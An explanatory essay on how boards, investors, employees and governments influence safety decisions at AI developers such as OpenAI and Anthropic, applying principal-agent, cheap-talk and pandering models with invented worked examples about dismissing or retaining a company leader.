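# How boards and outside stakeholders influence safety decisions at AI developers

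## Who oversees the leaders of an AI developer, and over which decisions?

AI developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. A chief executive and a few senior managers run each company day to day. A board of directors oversees them and can replace them. Investors, employees, customers and governments do not run the company, but each can threaten to withhold something the company needs.

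Safety decisions are the leaders' decisions that change the risk their AI systems pose to other people, such as whether to train a more capable model, whether to release it, what to forbid its users, when to stop, and how much to spend on safety work. A lay overseer is a person or body with power over the leaders but without the knowledge to check the technical judgement behind these decisions directly. Those who oversee the leaders are usually in this position. A director, for example, may know a great deal about finance or public policy but be unable to tell whether a test of a model's hacking skills was a good test.

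### The board and its tools

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, as jeanne-s (2026) sets out in a personal guide to their governance, so Delaware law supplies the default rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board manages the business itself or, as at large companies, directs the people who do. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided decisions into four steps: proposing, ratifying, carrying out and monitoring. Managers propose and carry out decisions, while the board ratifies and monitors them. Fama and Jensen hypothesised that organisations whose managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their own decisions, including nonprofits, survive partly by keeping these two roles separate. This arrangement limits the board, which mostly sees the options that managers choose to bring to it.

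The mildest thing a board can do is ask for a report. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state government's website, states that directors must read critically what management gives them. Control over pay is a stronger tool. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists salaries, stock options and the budget among the items that the board of a venture-backed company approves. The California Attorney General requires charity boards to review a chief executive's pay at hiring, at renewal and whenever it changes. Boards also approve strategy and policies. At an AI developer, the most important policy for safety decisions is the safety framework, a published document stating which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards.

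A veto is harsher because it stops a particular step management wants to take. For example, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds part of OpenAI, can halt the release of a model. The last tool is dismissal. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days.

To veto a release, directors need to assess only one model, but to dismiss a leader over safety, they need to assess that person's judgement across many decisions, most of which they know only from the leader's own account. Dismissal also affects the disputed decision only indirectly, by changing who makes it next.

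Directors answer to shareholders, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them, with or without cause. But if one class of shares carries the right to elect particular directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. This kind of rule allows a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to choose most of a board.

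### What directors owe, and who can complain

Company directors owe duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, but *The Delaware Way* explains that courts generally step in only for gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests, and to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. Whether to go ahead with a dangerous but lawful release is mostly a matter for the directors' business judgement. Courts will not revisit even an unwise decision so long as most of the board had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith.

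The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees about matters the directors reasonably believe are within those people's competence. A lay board that believes its chief executive about a model's safety, and has no reason to doubt him, is therefore well protected legally even if he was wrong. The same protection covers reliance on outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care, so a board can also get a second opinion and rely on it, though the law puts little pressure on it to do so.

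Directors of a nonprofit owe a further duty, called the duty of obedience, to follow the organisation's governing documents and carry out its mission. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Guide for Charity Board Members* describes all three duties. The details vary by state, but the outline is common. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, its board can turn down profit for the sake of the mission without wronging an owner. According to jeanne-s, this was the original reason for founding OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Shareholders can sue the directors of a company, but the people a charity exists to benefit generally cannot sue its directors, as Lorman's *501(C)(3) Organizations* notes, so the state's attorney general enforces the directors' duties. The California Attorney General has primary responsibility for overseeing charities in that state.

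OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies that name a public benefit in their charters. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The benefit has no priority over the other two (Practical Law, 2020). On safety and security questions, however, OpenAI's directors must put the mission first under conditions agreed with two attorneys general. A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

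The duty to balance is easy to satisfy. Directors meet it if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no direct duty to the public the company says it serves. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares. Once the company lists on a national exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic plans to list on Nasdaq, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites press estimates that value it at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. At the lower figure, 2% of the company would be worth $30 billion. After a listing, shareholders with $2 million of stock could sue, but they would have to meet the same legal standard to win.

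### Which decisions are safety decisions?

Five kinds recur, and each has a recent example:

- Whether to train more capable systems, and how. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's 2026 share prospectus as resting its business plan on AI that helps to build better AI.
- Whether and when to release a model. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a hundred million people signed up within two months.
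- What to restrict. In early 2026 Anthropic appears to have resisted pressure from the US Department of War in a dispute over military use of its models.
- Whether to pause or slow down. On thezvi's reading of the same prospectus, Anthropic will not slow the pace of development on its own and wants the whole industry to do it together.
- How to fund and staff safety work. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI systems, and the team's leaders left over what they saw as underinvestment.

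Executives normally make all five decisions, because proposing and carrying them out is their job. Boards approve budgets, which affects safety staffing, and at OpenAI a board committee can stop a release. Outsiders can rarely tell who made a given decision. In the Department of War dispute, jeanne-s found no sign in Anthropic's statements that the company's trust had taken part, and concluded that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had probably decided. The lack of any mention is weak evidence, since a trust can advise in private.

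Researchers below the executive level also make many decisions, such as which tests to run on a model and how to interpret an ambiguous result. These decisions narrow what the chief executive or the board can sensibly decide by the time a release reaches them.

### Who else can press, and with what

Here, a stakeholder is anyone outside top management with an interest in how the developer behaves. Stakeholders differ more in what they can grant or withhold than in what they want.

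Investors provide money and often have votes. Venture capital firms usually ask for board seats in return for their investment, and through the board they can influence who runs the company. But investing does not always bring votes. Anthropic's strategic partners hold shares that mostly carry no vote, while a single share belonging to a company of its seven founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An investor without votes can still withhold further funding. According to jeanne-s, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered OpenAI $30 billion and threatened to cut the sum to $20 billion unless OpenAI removed its limits on investors' returns. OpenAI removed the limits. Some investors also supply the computing capacity that a developer needs to train a large model.

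Employees can influence leaders by threatening to leave. Fan and Nguyen recount that in November 2023 nearly 670 of about 700 OpenAI staff threatened to resign and move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. This was an exit threat, a credible threat to withdraw labour, money or business unless somebody changes a decision. It was credible partly because, according to the staff, Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

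Customers can take their business elsewhere, and a few large ones can account for much of a developer's revenue. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Governments are customers too, but they also make laws and sometimes control a permission the company needs. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used their authority over charities to secure conditions when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Journalists, campaigners and the wider public can damage a company's reputation, which may lead it to lose recruits, customers or political goodwill. These groups have no standing to enforce a public benefit corporation's mission, although they may bear much of the risk.

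None of these forms of influence necessarily makes a developer more cautious. SoftBank used its money to remove a limit on private returns, and OpenAI's staff used their labour to restore a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Whether a stakeholder makes a developer safer depends on what it wants and what it knows.

### Why the overseer depends on the leader

Economists describe arrangements like these as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out with better information and interests of their own. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) also describes the older legal meaning, in which an agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The economic meaning is more useful here because it assumes that control is imperfect. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) introduced the term "agency costs" for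 the costs of this imperfect control. They consist of the expense of writing contracts and monitoring the agent, plus the value still lost because perfect enforcement would cost more than it saves.

The board is a principal and the chief executive its agent. The same relation holds between shareholders and the board, and between the chief executive and the research teams. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked who actually decides in such a chain. They separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model the principal studies the available projects and learns what they are worth with probability E. The agent learns it with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite project, worth B to her. An uninformed one accepts the agent's favourite, which is worth αB to her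 on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself.

As an illustration, if a board informs itself on one decision in ten and the chief executive on nine in ten, the chief executive's proposal goes through unexamined in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), even though the board keeps the formal right to decide. The board decides from its own knowledge in 10% of cases, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act.

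In the model, this kind of rubber-stamping is the best an uninformed board can do, because a project it picked blindly might be much worse. This holds only if α, the measure of how well the leader's interests match the board's, is positive. If the leader's favoured releases did more harm than good by the board's own standards, the board should refuse them even when it is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, but a real board has to estimate it, and much of its evidence about the leader's aims comes from the leader.

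The central difficulty with oversight by dismissal is that the overseer can remove the leader but depends on the leader to learn whether removal is warranted. A leader who expects the overseer to use information against him has a reason to share less of it. Aghion and Tirole find that communication can shrink when the principal holds formal authority and its aims differ enough from the agent's. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The board was objecting to the information it had received from him, and it did not cite any particular model or release.

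Aghion and Tirole also argue that real authority moves towards the agent when the principal is overloaded, the decision is urgent or several superiors share the oversight, even if the principal keeps formal authority. AI developers plausibly meet all three conditions. Their directors mostly have other jobs, competitors' releases put pressure on the timetable, and a foundation or trust may share the oversight with a board and large investors.

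Overseers vary a good deal in how much they know about AI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sat on the board that dismissed Altman. Anthropic intends its five trustees to have expertise in areas including AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Most research staff are experts, and a researcher with no formal authority over the chief executive may understand a model's dangers better than anyone on the board. Overseers also need access to information. An expert director who sees only a short summary of the safety tests still depends on whoever wrote it, though she will probably ask better questions about it than a lay director would.

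## When should a board that cannot judge the technical work dismiss the leader?

A board that cannot check a leader's technical judgement can still count what goes wrong under him and compare him with whoever would take over. Keeping or dismissing him is then a bet on one of two people, and the board can use probability theory to work out how far a given event should shift the odds. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

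### A worked example

Suppose a leader is either careful or careless, and the board believes with probability 0.8 that he is careful. In any year a careful leader has a 10% chance of a serious safety incident and a careless one has a 40% chance. After an incident, Bayes' rule divides the chance that the leader is careful and has an incident by the overall chance of an incident:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5.

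One incident therefore takes the board from fairly confident to even odds. A year without one would have raised its belief to about 0.86.

Whether a 0.5 chance that the leader is careful justifies dismissing him depends on who would replace him. The board knows less about outsiders, so suppose it gives a replacement a 0.7 chance of being careful. Let V be the value to the board of having a careful leader instead of a careless one. Keeping the present leader is worth 0.5V on average and replacing him is worth 0.7V, so dismissal is worthwhile only if the total losses it causes, such as severance pay, lost time and departing staff, are less than 0.2V. Before the incident, the board thought the leader more likely to be careful than a replacement, so dismissal would not have been worthwhile even without those losses.

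If a board follows this rule, half of the leaders it dismisses after one incident will be careful people who had bad luck. The rule is still the best one available to a board with only this information, so dismissing a good leader does not prove that the board reasoned badly.

The 40% figure matters a great deal, and a lay board is poorly placed to estimate it. If a careless leader's chance of an incident were only 15%, because most incidents at AI developers would happen whoever was in charge, one incident would lower the board's belief only to 0.73. The leader would still look slightly better than his replacement, so the board should keep him. Two directors who agree on everything that happened can therefore disagree about dismissal because they disagree about how much a leader can do to prevent incidents, which is partly a technical question.

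The example also treats carefulness as a fixed trait. A post about founder-owned firms on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024) argues that a founder's competencies may stop serving a firm well as it grows and diversifies. Similarly, the habits of an AI developer's leader could be adequate for weak models but inadequate for stronger ones, even if the leader hasn't changed. The board should then give less weight to old evidence about the leader, so it has less to base its decision on.

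### A clean record when disasters are rare

Suppose the incident is instead a catastrophe, with a yearly chance of 0.1% under a careful leader and 0.4% under a careless one. A careless leader is still four times as dangerous, but a clean year now raises the board's belief that the leader is careful only from 0.80 to about 0.8005, because almost every leader of either kind has a clean year. After ten clean years the belief is still below 0.81. The board would need about 135 clean years to learn as much as it did from a single clean year in the first example.

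If the catastrophe would do a hundred times as much damage as the serious incident, the expected yearly benefit of a careful leader is the same as before. The board therefore has as much reason as ever to want a careful leader, but it has almost no way of telling from the record whether it has one. A catastrophe would still lower its belief that the leader is careful to 0.5. On its starting beliefs, however, the board would wait about 850 years on average for a catastrophe, and the harm would already have happened by the time it learned anything from one.

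Boards can try to get around this by looking at more frequent events, such as near misses, breaches of the company's own safety framework, or tests that staff skipped before a release. If these occur at a rate of 10% a year under a careful leader and 40% under a careless one, they are as useful as the incidents in the first example. But the board usually hears about them from management. Suppose a careful leader reports every near miss and a careless one reports a quarter of them. The board then receives reports at the same rate, 10% a year, from both, and cannot use a report to tell which kind of leader it has. If the careless leader hides even more, a reported near miss becomes evidence that the leader is careful. A board that counts every report against the leader will be punishing candour, and a leader who expects this may change safety decisions as well as what gets reported.

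### How a threat to leave protects a leader

An exit threat increases the board's expected loss from dismissing the leader, and can do so without changing anybody's view of the leader. Let V be the value of a careful leader to the board. Suppose that dismissal always involves a loss of 0.05V, and that a mass resignation in protest would add a loss of V. If the board expects the resignation with probability q, dismissal is worthwhile only when the gain from replacing the leader exceeds 0.05V + qV. The table gives the highest q at which dismissal is still worthwhile.

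| What the board has seen | Belief that the leader is careful | Gain from replacing him, before costs | Dismissal pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.80 | −0.10V | Never pays |
| One incident | 0.50 | 0.20V | 15% |
| An incident in each of two years | 0.20 | 0.50V | 45% |
| Proof that he is careless | 0 | 0.70V | 65% |

After one incident, even a modest chance of a staff walkout, such as 20%, is enough to make keeping the leader the better choice. Above 65%, no evidence makes dismissal worthwhile, because keeping a leader the board knows to be careless is less harmful to it than the risk of losing the staff. The board can still legally dismiss the leader, but a leader who understands these figures has no reason to fear dismissal.

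Aghion and Tirole's concept of contingent delegation helps to explain what has gone wrong here. An agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can overrule him afterwards at a high cost. She does so only when the loss from leaving him alone exceeds that cost, so he gets his way on minor disagreements but not on major ones. Their examples include the impeachment of a president and the removal of managers after a takeover, where the cost may be a severance package or a premium on the share price. Contingent delegation works as long as the cost of stepping in is higher than the stakes in minor disagreements and lower than the stakes in major ones. An exit threat can push the cost above the stakes in major disagreements too, which gives the agent full control in practice.

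The threat is credible only if the people making it would rather leave than stay when the board refuses to give way. A firm offer of work elsewhere makes leaving easier. People are also more likely to leave if they expect their colleagues to, since a company that has lost most of its researchers is a worse place to work. Support for a walkout may therefore build quickly once enough people expect it to happen, and a board that estimated q at 10% on Friday could reasonably put it at 80% on Monday. Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out the agent's option to quit, because the principal's choices in that model never leave the agent worse off on average. They note that the option matters once the principal's preferred project could badly hurt the agent. A pause that halves the value of employees' shares would be an example.

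A threat by staff to leave if the leader is dismissed can also tell the board something about him. Researchers see more of the leader's conduct than directors do, so their support may be a reason to think better of him. Suppose that staff would threaten to leave with probability 0.9 if he were careful and 0.6 if he were careless. If the board thought after one incident that he was careful with probability 0.5, the threat would raise that probability to 0.6 and halve the gain from dismissal. But if staff would defend any leader who was about to make them rich, the threat would be equally likely in both cases and should not change the board's view of him. The board would still have to consider the harm that losing the staff would do.

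The same reasoning covers threats by investors and customers, and also threats to leave if the leader stays. If safety researchers say they will resign unless he goes, the board loses more by keeping him, and its decision depends on the difference between that loss and the loss from dismissing him. A group that will leave whatever the board decides has no influence on the decision.

### What a leader's own account can tell the board

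Because a board can learn so little from a clean record, it has to rely heavily on what the leader tells it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much an expert's advice can convey when the expert has a stake in the decision. A better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty, the receiver cannot check the message, and both know how far their preferences differ. Under these conditions, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

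To apply this to a release, let a number between 0 and 1 measure how safe a new model is, with every value equally likely, and let the board choose on the same scale how widely to release it. The board wants the breadth of release to match the model's safety. The leader wants it wider by a fixed amount, his bias. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2007, restate the formula for this case. The largest possible number of distinguishable messages is the smallest whole number that is at least

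−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/bias).

With a bias of 1/20, the formula gives 2.7, which rounds up to a maximum of three distinguishable messages from the leader. With a bias of 1/4 it gives exactly 1, and larger biases also leave the leader with only one possible message, which is the same as giving the board no advice.

Precise claims invite exaggeration. If the board believed exact figures, a leader with a model rated 0.40 would report 0.45 to get the release he wanted. The board would learn to discount his figures, and they would stop being informative. The leader will report ranges truthfully only if, on the border between two of them, he gains nothing by claiming the higher one. For a bias of 1/20, the ranges that meet this condition are 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. At the 0.47 border, the leader would like a release of about 0.52. The board would choose 0.30 if he reported the middle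 range and 0.73 if he reported the top one, and these are equally far from what he wants.

Of the three ranges, "this model is safe" covers more than half of the scale, while "this model is dangerous" covers only a narrow band at the bottom. A board should therefore learn most from statements that go against the leader's interest and very little from reassurance. Coarse advice is still useful, since by the same formulas three messages remove about 81% of the board's initial uncertainty, measured as variance. The serious problem arises when the leader's and the board's aims differ so much that the board can learn nothing from the leader's advice.

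Several of these assumptions are doubtful at an AI developer. An AI model's safety is not a single number, and a board rarely knows how large its leader's bias is. A leader can also face consequences for what he tells the board. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into two groups, one that includes Sobel and Crawford's model and another in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie. A chief executive's report on safety tests probably belongs somewhere between the two. Colleagues know what the tests found and may contradict him later, but hardly anyone can contradict his view of what a borderline result means.

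A board that cannot judge the technical work is in a stronger position when evidence can be verified. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if one of the available projects would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve any project until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful one. Similarly, a board could withhold approval of a release until the leader proved that the model was not dangerous, without having to know this itself beforehand. Aghion and Tirole assume, though, that the principal can verify such evidence instantly and at no cost. A lay board would need someone else to verify it, and tests that fail to find a dangerous ability do not prove its absence.

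### Why a tougher board may hear less

Crawford and Sobel assume that the leader will say something, but Adams and Ferreira ask when a chief executive would rather keep the board uninformed. In their model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, and monitoring means imposing its own choice of project. It does both jobs better if he tells it what he knows, because directors have time to investigate only one set of projects and he knows which set matters. But he prefers a somewhat different project from the one shareholders want, and he values control for its own sake.

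Independence in this model means that directors find it easier to oppose the chief executive. If he tells the board what he knows, its chance of taking over the decision rises by I × s, where I is its independence on a scale from 0 to 1 and s is the uncertainty that would remain after its advice. He weighs better advice against the greater risk of losing control. If he values control highly enough, he never shares his information with a board whose independence exceeds a certain threshold. Shareholders may then do better with a less independent board, because a board without his information advises and intervenes less effectively.

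The strength of this effect depends a lot on how far apart the two sides are. With a fully independent board and a chief executive whose preferred project lies 1/20 from the shareholders', Adams and Ferreira's formula implies that he stays silent only if he values control at more than 50 times the average loss from choosing a project blindly. If the gap is 1/5, about five times that loss is enough. When aims differ more, the board's advice is vaguer, so he loses less by going without it. The board is also more uncertain, which makes it more eager to take over once it is informed.

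Adams and Ferreira argue against simply punishing a chief executive who stays silent, because directors spend little time in the firm and may not know what information they need. The chief executive may also have nothing to report, in which case the board would be punishing honest ignorance. This objection is strong at an AI developer, where even the leader may not know what a new model can do.

Overruling the leader instead of dismissing him may not solve the problem either. Chief executives dislike being overruled partly because they lose the respect of their subordinates and their reputation in the job market suffers. Adams and Ferreira cite Joseph L. Bower's 2002 argument that a formal vote against a chief executive is "tantamount to firing" him. If he is right, a leader may withhold about as much information from a board that can veto his releases as from one that is considering dismissing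 him.

Adams and Ferreira's model can be read as support for friendly boards at AI developers. It shows that when the chief executive is very likely to be the only one with the information, shareholders always prefer a board he will share it with. But he shares it only because he wants advice in return. Lay directors can offer useful advice about finance or politics, but much less about whether an AI system is safe. If their advice on safety is worth nothing, a leader who values control will stay silent however friendly they are. A friendly board is therefore most likely to get candour on subjects its directors already understand.

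Aghion and Tirole's finding that an agent may tell less to a principal who holds formal authority does not depend on her giving him advice. Let β be the share of his best possible payoff that the agent expects when the principal chooses, and e, as before, the chance that he is informed. If the principal is informed, the agent gets β of that payoff. If she is not, he gets all of it with probability e, because she approves whatever he proposes. He therefore gains from helping her learn only if β is greater than e, and the more likely he is to be informed, the less he gains. A chief executive who is informed nine times in ten will volunteer information only if the board's choices would give him more than nine-tenths of what he would get from his own.

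Closer inspection can also discourage an agent from gathering information, because what he learns matters less when the principal is likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as tax evasion or embezzlement, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. A release that breaks a specific rule in a safety framework resembles those cases, while a danger that nobody has yet thought to write a rule about is closer to their model. Even under a very intrusive board, though, an AI developer would have commercial reasons to study a new system.

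### How success weakens a board

All these models assume that shareholders or the law have settled how independent the board is. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, let the chief executive influence it. In their model, he and the existing directors negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who fills vacant seats. His bargaining power comes from how able the directors think he is compared with his possible successors, and they update that estimate as results come in. A chief executive with good results can secure directors who are less independent and monitor him less.

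The worked example shows where this power comes from. A clean year raises the board's belief that the leader is careful from 0.80 to 0.86 and widens his lead over a replacement from 0.10V to 0.16V. The board would lose that lead if he left, so it will give up something to keep him. Giving a sympathetic colleague a board seat may seem a small concession by comparison. Conceding is a reasonable response to evidence that favours the leader, but it leaves the board weaker if the evidence changes.

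Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, reviewed the empirical research and concluded that boards seem to evolve with the chief executive's bargaining power relative to existing directors. That fits the model, but the model is difficult to test cleanly because, as Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach stress in a survey, a board's make-up and its actions are determined together. When a successful leader has a passive board, the board's passivity might have allowed the success or resulted from it.

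The model's weakest assumption for safety decisions is that directors form a single estimate of ability. An AI developer's chief executive needs at least two abilities, building a business and controlling danger, and evidence about the first arrives much faster. Directors see revenue every quarter, but a clean safety record is almost no evidence about rare disasters. Commercial success could therefore win a leader a more compliant board when the directors have learned hardly anything about how careful he is. He has less bargaining power with the directors if a separate body chooses them, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does for a majority of its board, though he could still try to influence the trustees.

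### When the overseer is the one who is mistaken

Most of this theory treats the leader as the source of the trouble, but Goshen and Squire (2017) argue in *Principal Costs* that investors also do damage when they exercise control. They divide the costs of running a company into four kinds, because managers and the investors who oversee them can each make honest mistakes or act disloyally. "Competence costs" come from honest mistakes, which are due to a lack of expertise, information or talent, and "conflict costs" come from disloyalty.

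Goshen and Squire's central assumption is that moving control from one side to the other always lowers one side's costs and raises the other's. Investors who hand control to skilled managers avoid their own mistakes but expose themselves to disloyalty. Taking control back has the opposite effect. How much of one cost a company must accept to reduce the other depends on its business and the people involved, so Goshen and Squire conclude that no structure is best for every company. They give the example of activist hedge funds, which hold managers to account but sometimes attack firms whose managers are doing well.

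Dismissing a careful leader after an unlucky incident is a competence cost of this kind, and lay directors are especially likely to make this mistake. The theory therefore gives a reason to make dismissal somewhat harder, even at a company whose leaders may be careless, but it does not determine how much harder. Its main empirical prediction is that, after proper adjustment for differences between firms, no particular governance structure will be correlated with higher company value. Goshen and Squire say that most studies fit this prediction better than the view that more shareholder power is always good. However, a finding of no correlation is weak support, because imprecise data would often produce the same result.

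A larger difficulty is that Goshen and Squire want the structure that gives a company's investors the highest total return, but much of the harm from a careless release could fall on people who own no shares. A structure that is efficient for investors may leave a leader too free, or a board too timid, from the public's point of view. They ask lawmakers to presume that a company's chosen structure is efficient "in the absence of clear market failures". Economists ordinarily count uncompensated harm to outsiders as a market failure, so the presumption is weakest for safety decisions.

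## How does the threat of dismissal change a leader's safety decisions?

A leader who knows how the board will judge him can adjust his decisions to suit. Political scientists have studied this in elected politicians, who also answer to people less informed than themselves. *Political Machinations* (Chipman, 2016) describes a model by Kenneth Shotts, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron of when a politician will back a popular policy that she believes is against the public's interest. They call this pandering. A leader at an AI developer panders if, to keep his job, he makes the safety decision the board already believes is right when his own, better information suggests it is wrong.

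In an example from Snyder (2011), California governor Earl Warren faced a difficult re-election in 1950 and proposed that all state employees swear they were not Communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a plan to require loyalty oaths from the state university's faculty. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show he knew the new law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

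### A board that favours release

The numbers in this example are invented. A new model is either ready for release or needs a delay, and the board thinks there is a 60% chance that release is right. Half of all leaders are able and know which choice is right. The other half are weak and have only a signal, such as ambiguous test results, that is right 70% of the time. A replacement also has a 50% chance of being able. The board sees what the leader decides but must keep or dismiss him before anyone learns whether he was right.

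Suppose a weak leader's signal points to delay. The chance that delay really is right is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61,

so he should delay. If weak leaders always follow their signals, however, the board will hold a delay against him. Able leaders release 60% of the time, because release is right that often, while weak leaders release only 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). The board's belief that the leader is able is therefore 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.54) = 0.53 after a release and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.46) = 0.47 after a delay. A replacement is able with probability 0.5, so the board keeps leaders who release and dismisses leaders who delay. Explaining the test results would not save a weak leader. The board cannot check them, and an able leader would have no doubts to explain.

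But if weak leaders always released, only able ones would delay, and the board would take a delay as proof of ability. The two pressures balance when weak leaders release as often as able ones. To raise their release rate from 54% to 60%, weak leaders must override (0.60 − 0.54) / 0.46, or about 13%, of their "delay" signals. The board's belief that the leader is able then stays at 0.5 whether he releases or delays, so it has no reason to prefer keeping him or replacing him.

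For this to be an equilibrium, a weak leader with a "delay" signal must also be indifferent between delaying and releasing. Delaying gives him a 61% chance of being right, and releasing gives him 39%. If he values his job as much as being right, he is indifferent when delaying raises his risk of dismissal by the same 22 percentage points, for example because the board keeps everyone who releases and 78% of those who delay. The leader must be unable to predict how directors will vote, but they need not vote at random. Able leaders never pander here, because they would give up the certainty of being right.

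Pandering raises the number of wrong releases from 12 to about 16 in every hundred decisions by weak leaders, and lowers the number of wrong delays from 18 to about 16. The net loss is only about one extra mistake, which is small if both kinds of mistake are equally bad but could be large if a wrong release does much more damage than a wrong delay. The board also gains nothing in return, because it can no longer learn anything about the leader's ability from his decision.

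Pandering increases with the board's confidence in release. If the board thought release was right with probability 0.65, weak leaders would override about 20% of their "delay" signals. If that probability were above 0.70, a single "delay" signal would no longer outweigh the case for release, so a weak leader could reasonably ignore it.

If the board instead thinks delay is right with probability 0.6, the same figures apply with release and delay swapped. Weak leaders override 13% of their "release" signals and hold back models they believe are probably fit for release. The threat of dismissal therefore pushes leaders towards the decision the board already favours. A board that worries a lot about AI risk will get more delays, including some that its leader thinks are pointless.

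### Whether the board learns the outcome in time

Now suppose the board learns whether the decision was right before it decides whether to keep the leader. If weak leaders follow their signals, a correct decision, whether to release or delay, raises the board's estimate of the probability that the leader is able to 0.59, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. A weak leader with a "delay" signal then keeps his job with probability 0.61 if he delays and 0.39 if he releases, so he has no reason to pander. If he values his job and being right equally, this remains true as long as the board learns the outcomes of both releases and delays more than about 64% of the time.

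At an AI developer, though, the outcomes of releases are much easier to observe than the outcomes of delays. The harm from a dangerous model may show within months of its release, but if the company holds the model back, nobody sees the harm that would have happened. Snyder describes a similar problem in Shotts and Scott Ashworth's model of elections, in which voters keep an incumbent who made a popular choice unless he is proved wrong, but keep one who made an unpopular choice only if he is proved right. When the board favours release, a leader who delays must likewise be proved right to keep the job, which is rarely possible.

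In the illustration, exposing every bad release does not stop weak leaders from overriding their "delay" signals. If the board always learns how a release turned out but never learns whether a delay was right, weak leaders still override 13% of these signals, because a release at least gives them a chance of being proved right. The pressure is greater on a leader who is slightly behind his likely successor. If a replacement is able with probability 0.55, weak leaders override about 29%. In practice, boards can get some evidence about delays, for instance when outside testers examine the withheld model or a competitor releases a similar one.

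In Chipman's account, pandering also depends on when the retention decision comes and how close the outcome is likely to be. Early in a politician's term, voters have time to see that an unpopular policy worked, but just before an election they do not. A politician who is far ahead can ignore the pressure to pander, and one who is far behind may choose an unpopular policy, hoping voters come round to it. The illustration gives a similar pattern. If a replacement had a 0.4 probability of being able, the leader would keep his job even after a delay and could follow his evidence. At 0.65, he would lose his job even if his decision proved right, so he would again have no reason to pander.

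Some evidence for this comes from American presidents. Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals made between 1972 and 1999. According to the press account on Newswise, presidents whose approval was well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. Presidents also followed public opinion most closely when re-election was near. These patterns fit the theory, but a president's proposals can also affect his popularity, and budget proposals are very different from releases of AI models. Unlike voters, directors can also question a leader privately and at length.

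Ashworth and Shotts found that informative media usually reduce pandering but can make it worse. A politician may avoid an unpopular policy he believes in if he fears that the media will mistakenly condemn it. Media that criticise him only when the evidence is overwhelming can leave him freer to do what he thinks is right. By analogy, a safety evaluator who sometimes wrongly calls a justified delay unnecessary could make a leader less willing to delay. This would matter most if the board acted on the evaluator's verdict without considering how reliable it was.

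### Rewarding what the board can measure

Pandering concerns one decision at a time, but a leader also divides his attention among many tasks, some of which the board can measure better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an agent who splits his effort between several tasks. His pay depends on measures of performance, each of which combines the effect of his effort with random noise. He dislikes risk, so the principal must pay him extra to accept pay that depends on a noisy measure. If a task is very hard to measure, rewarding it costs more than it is worth.

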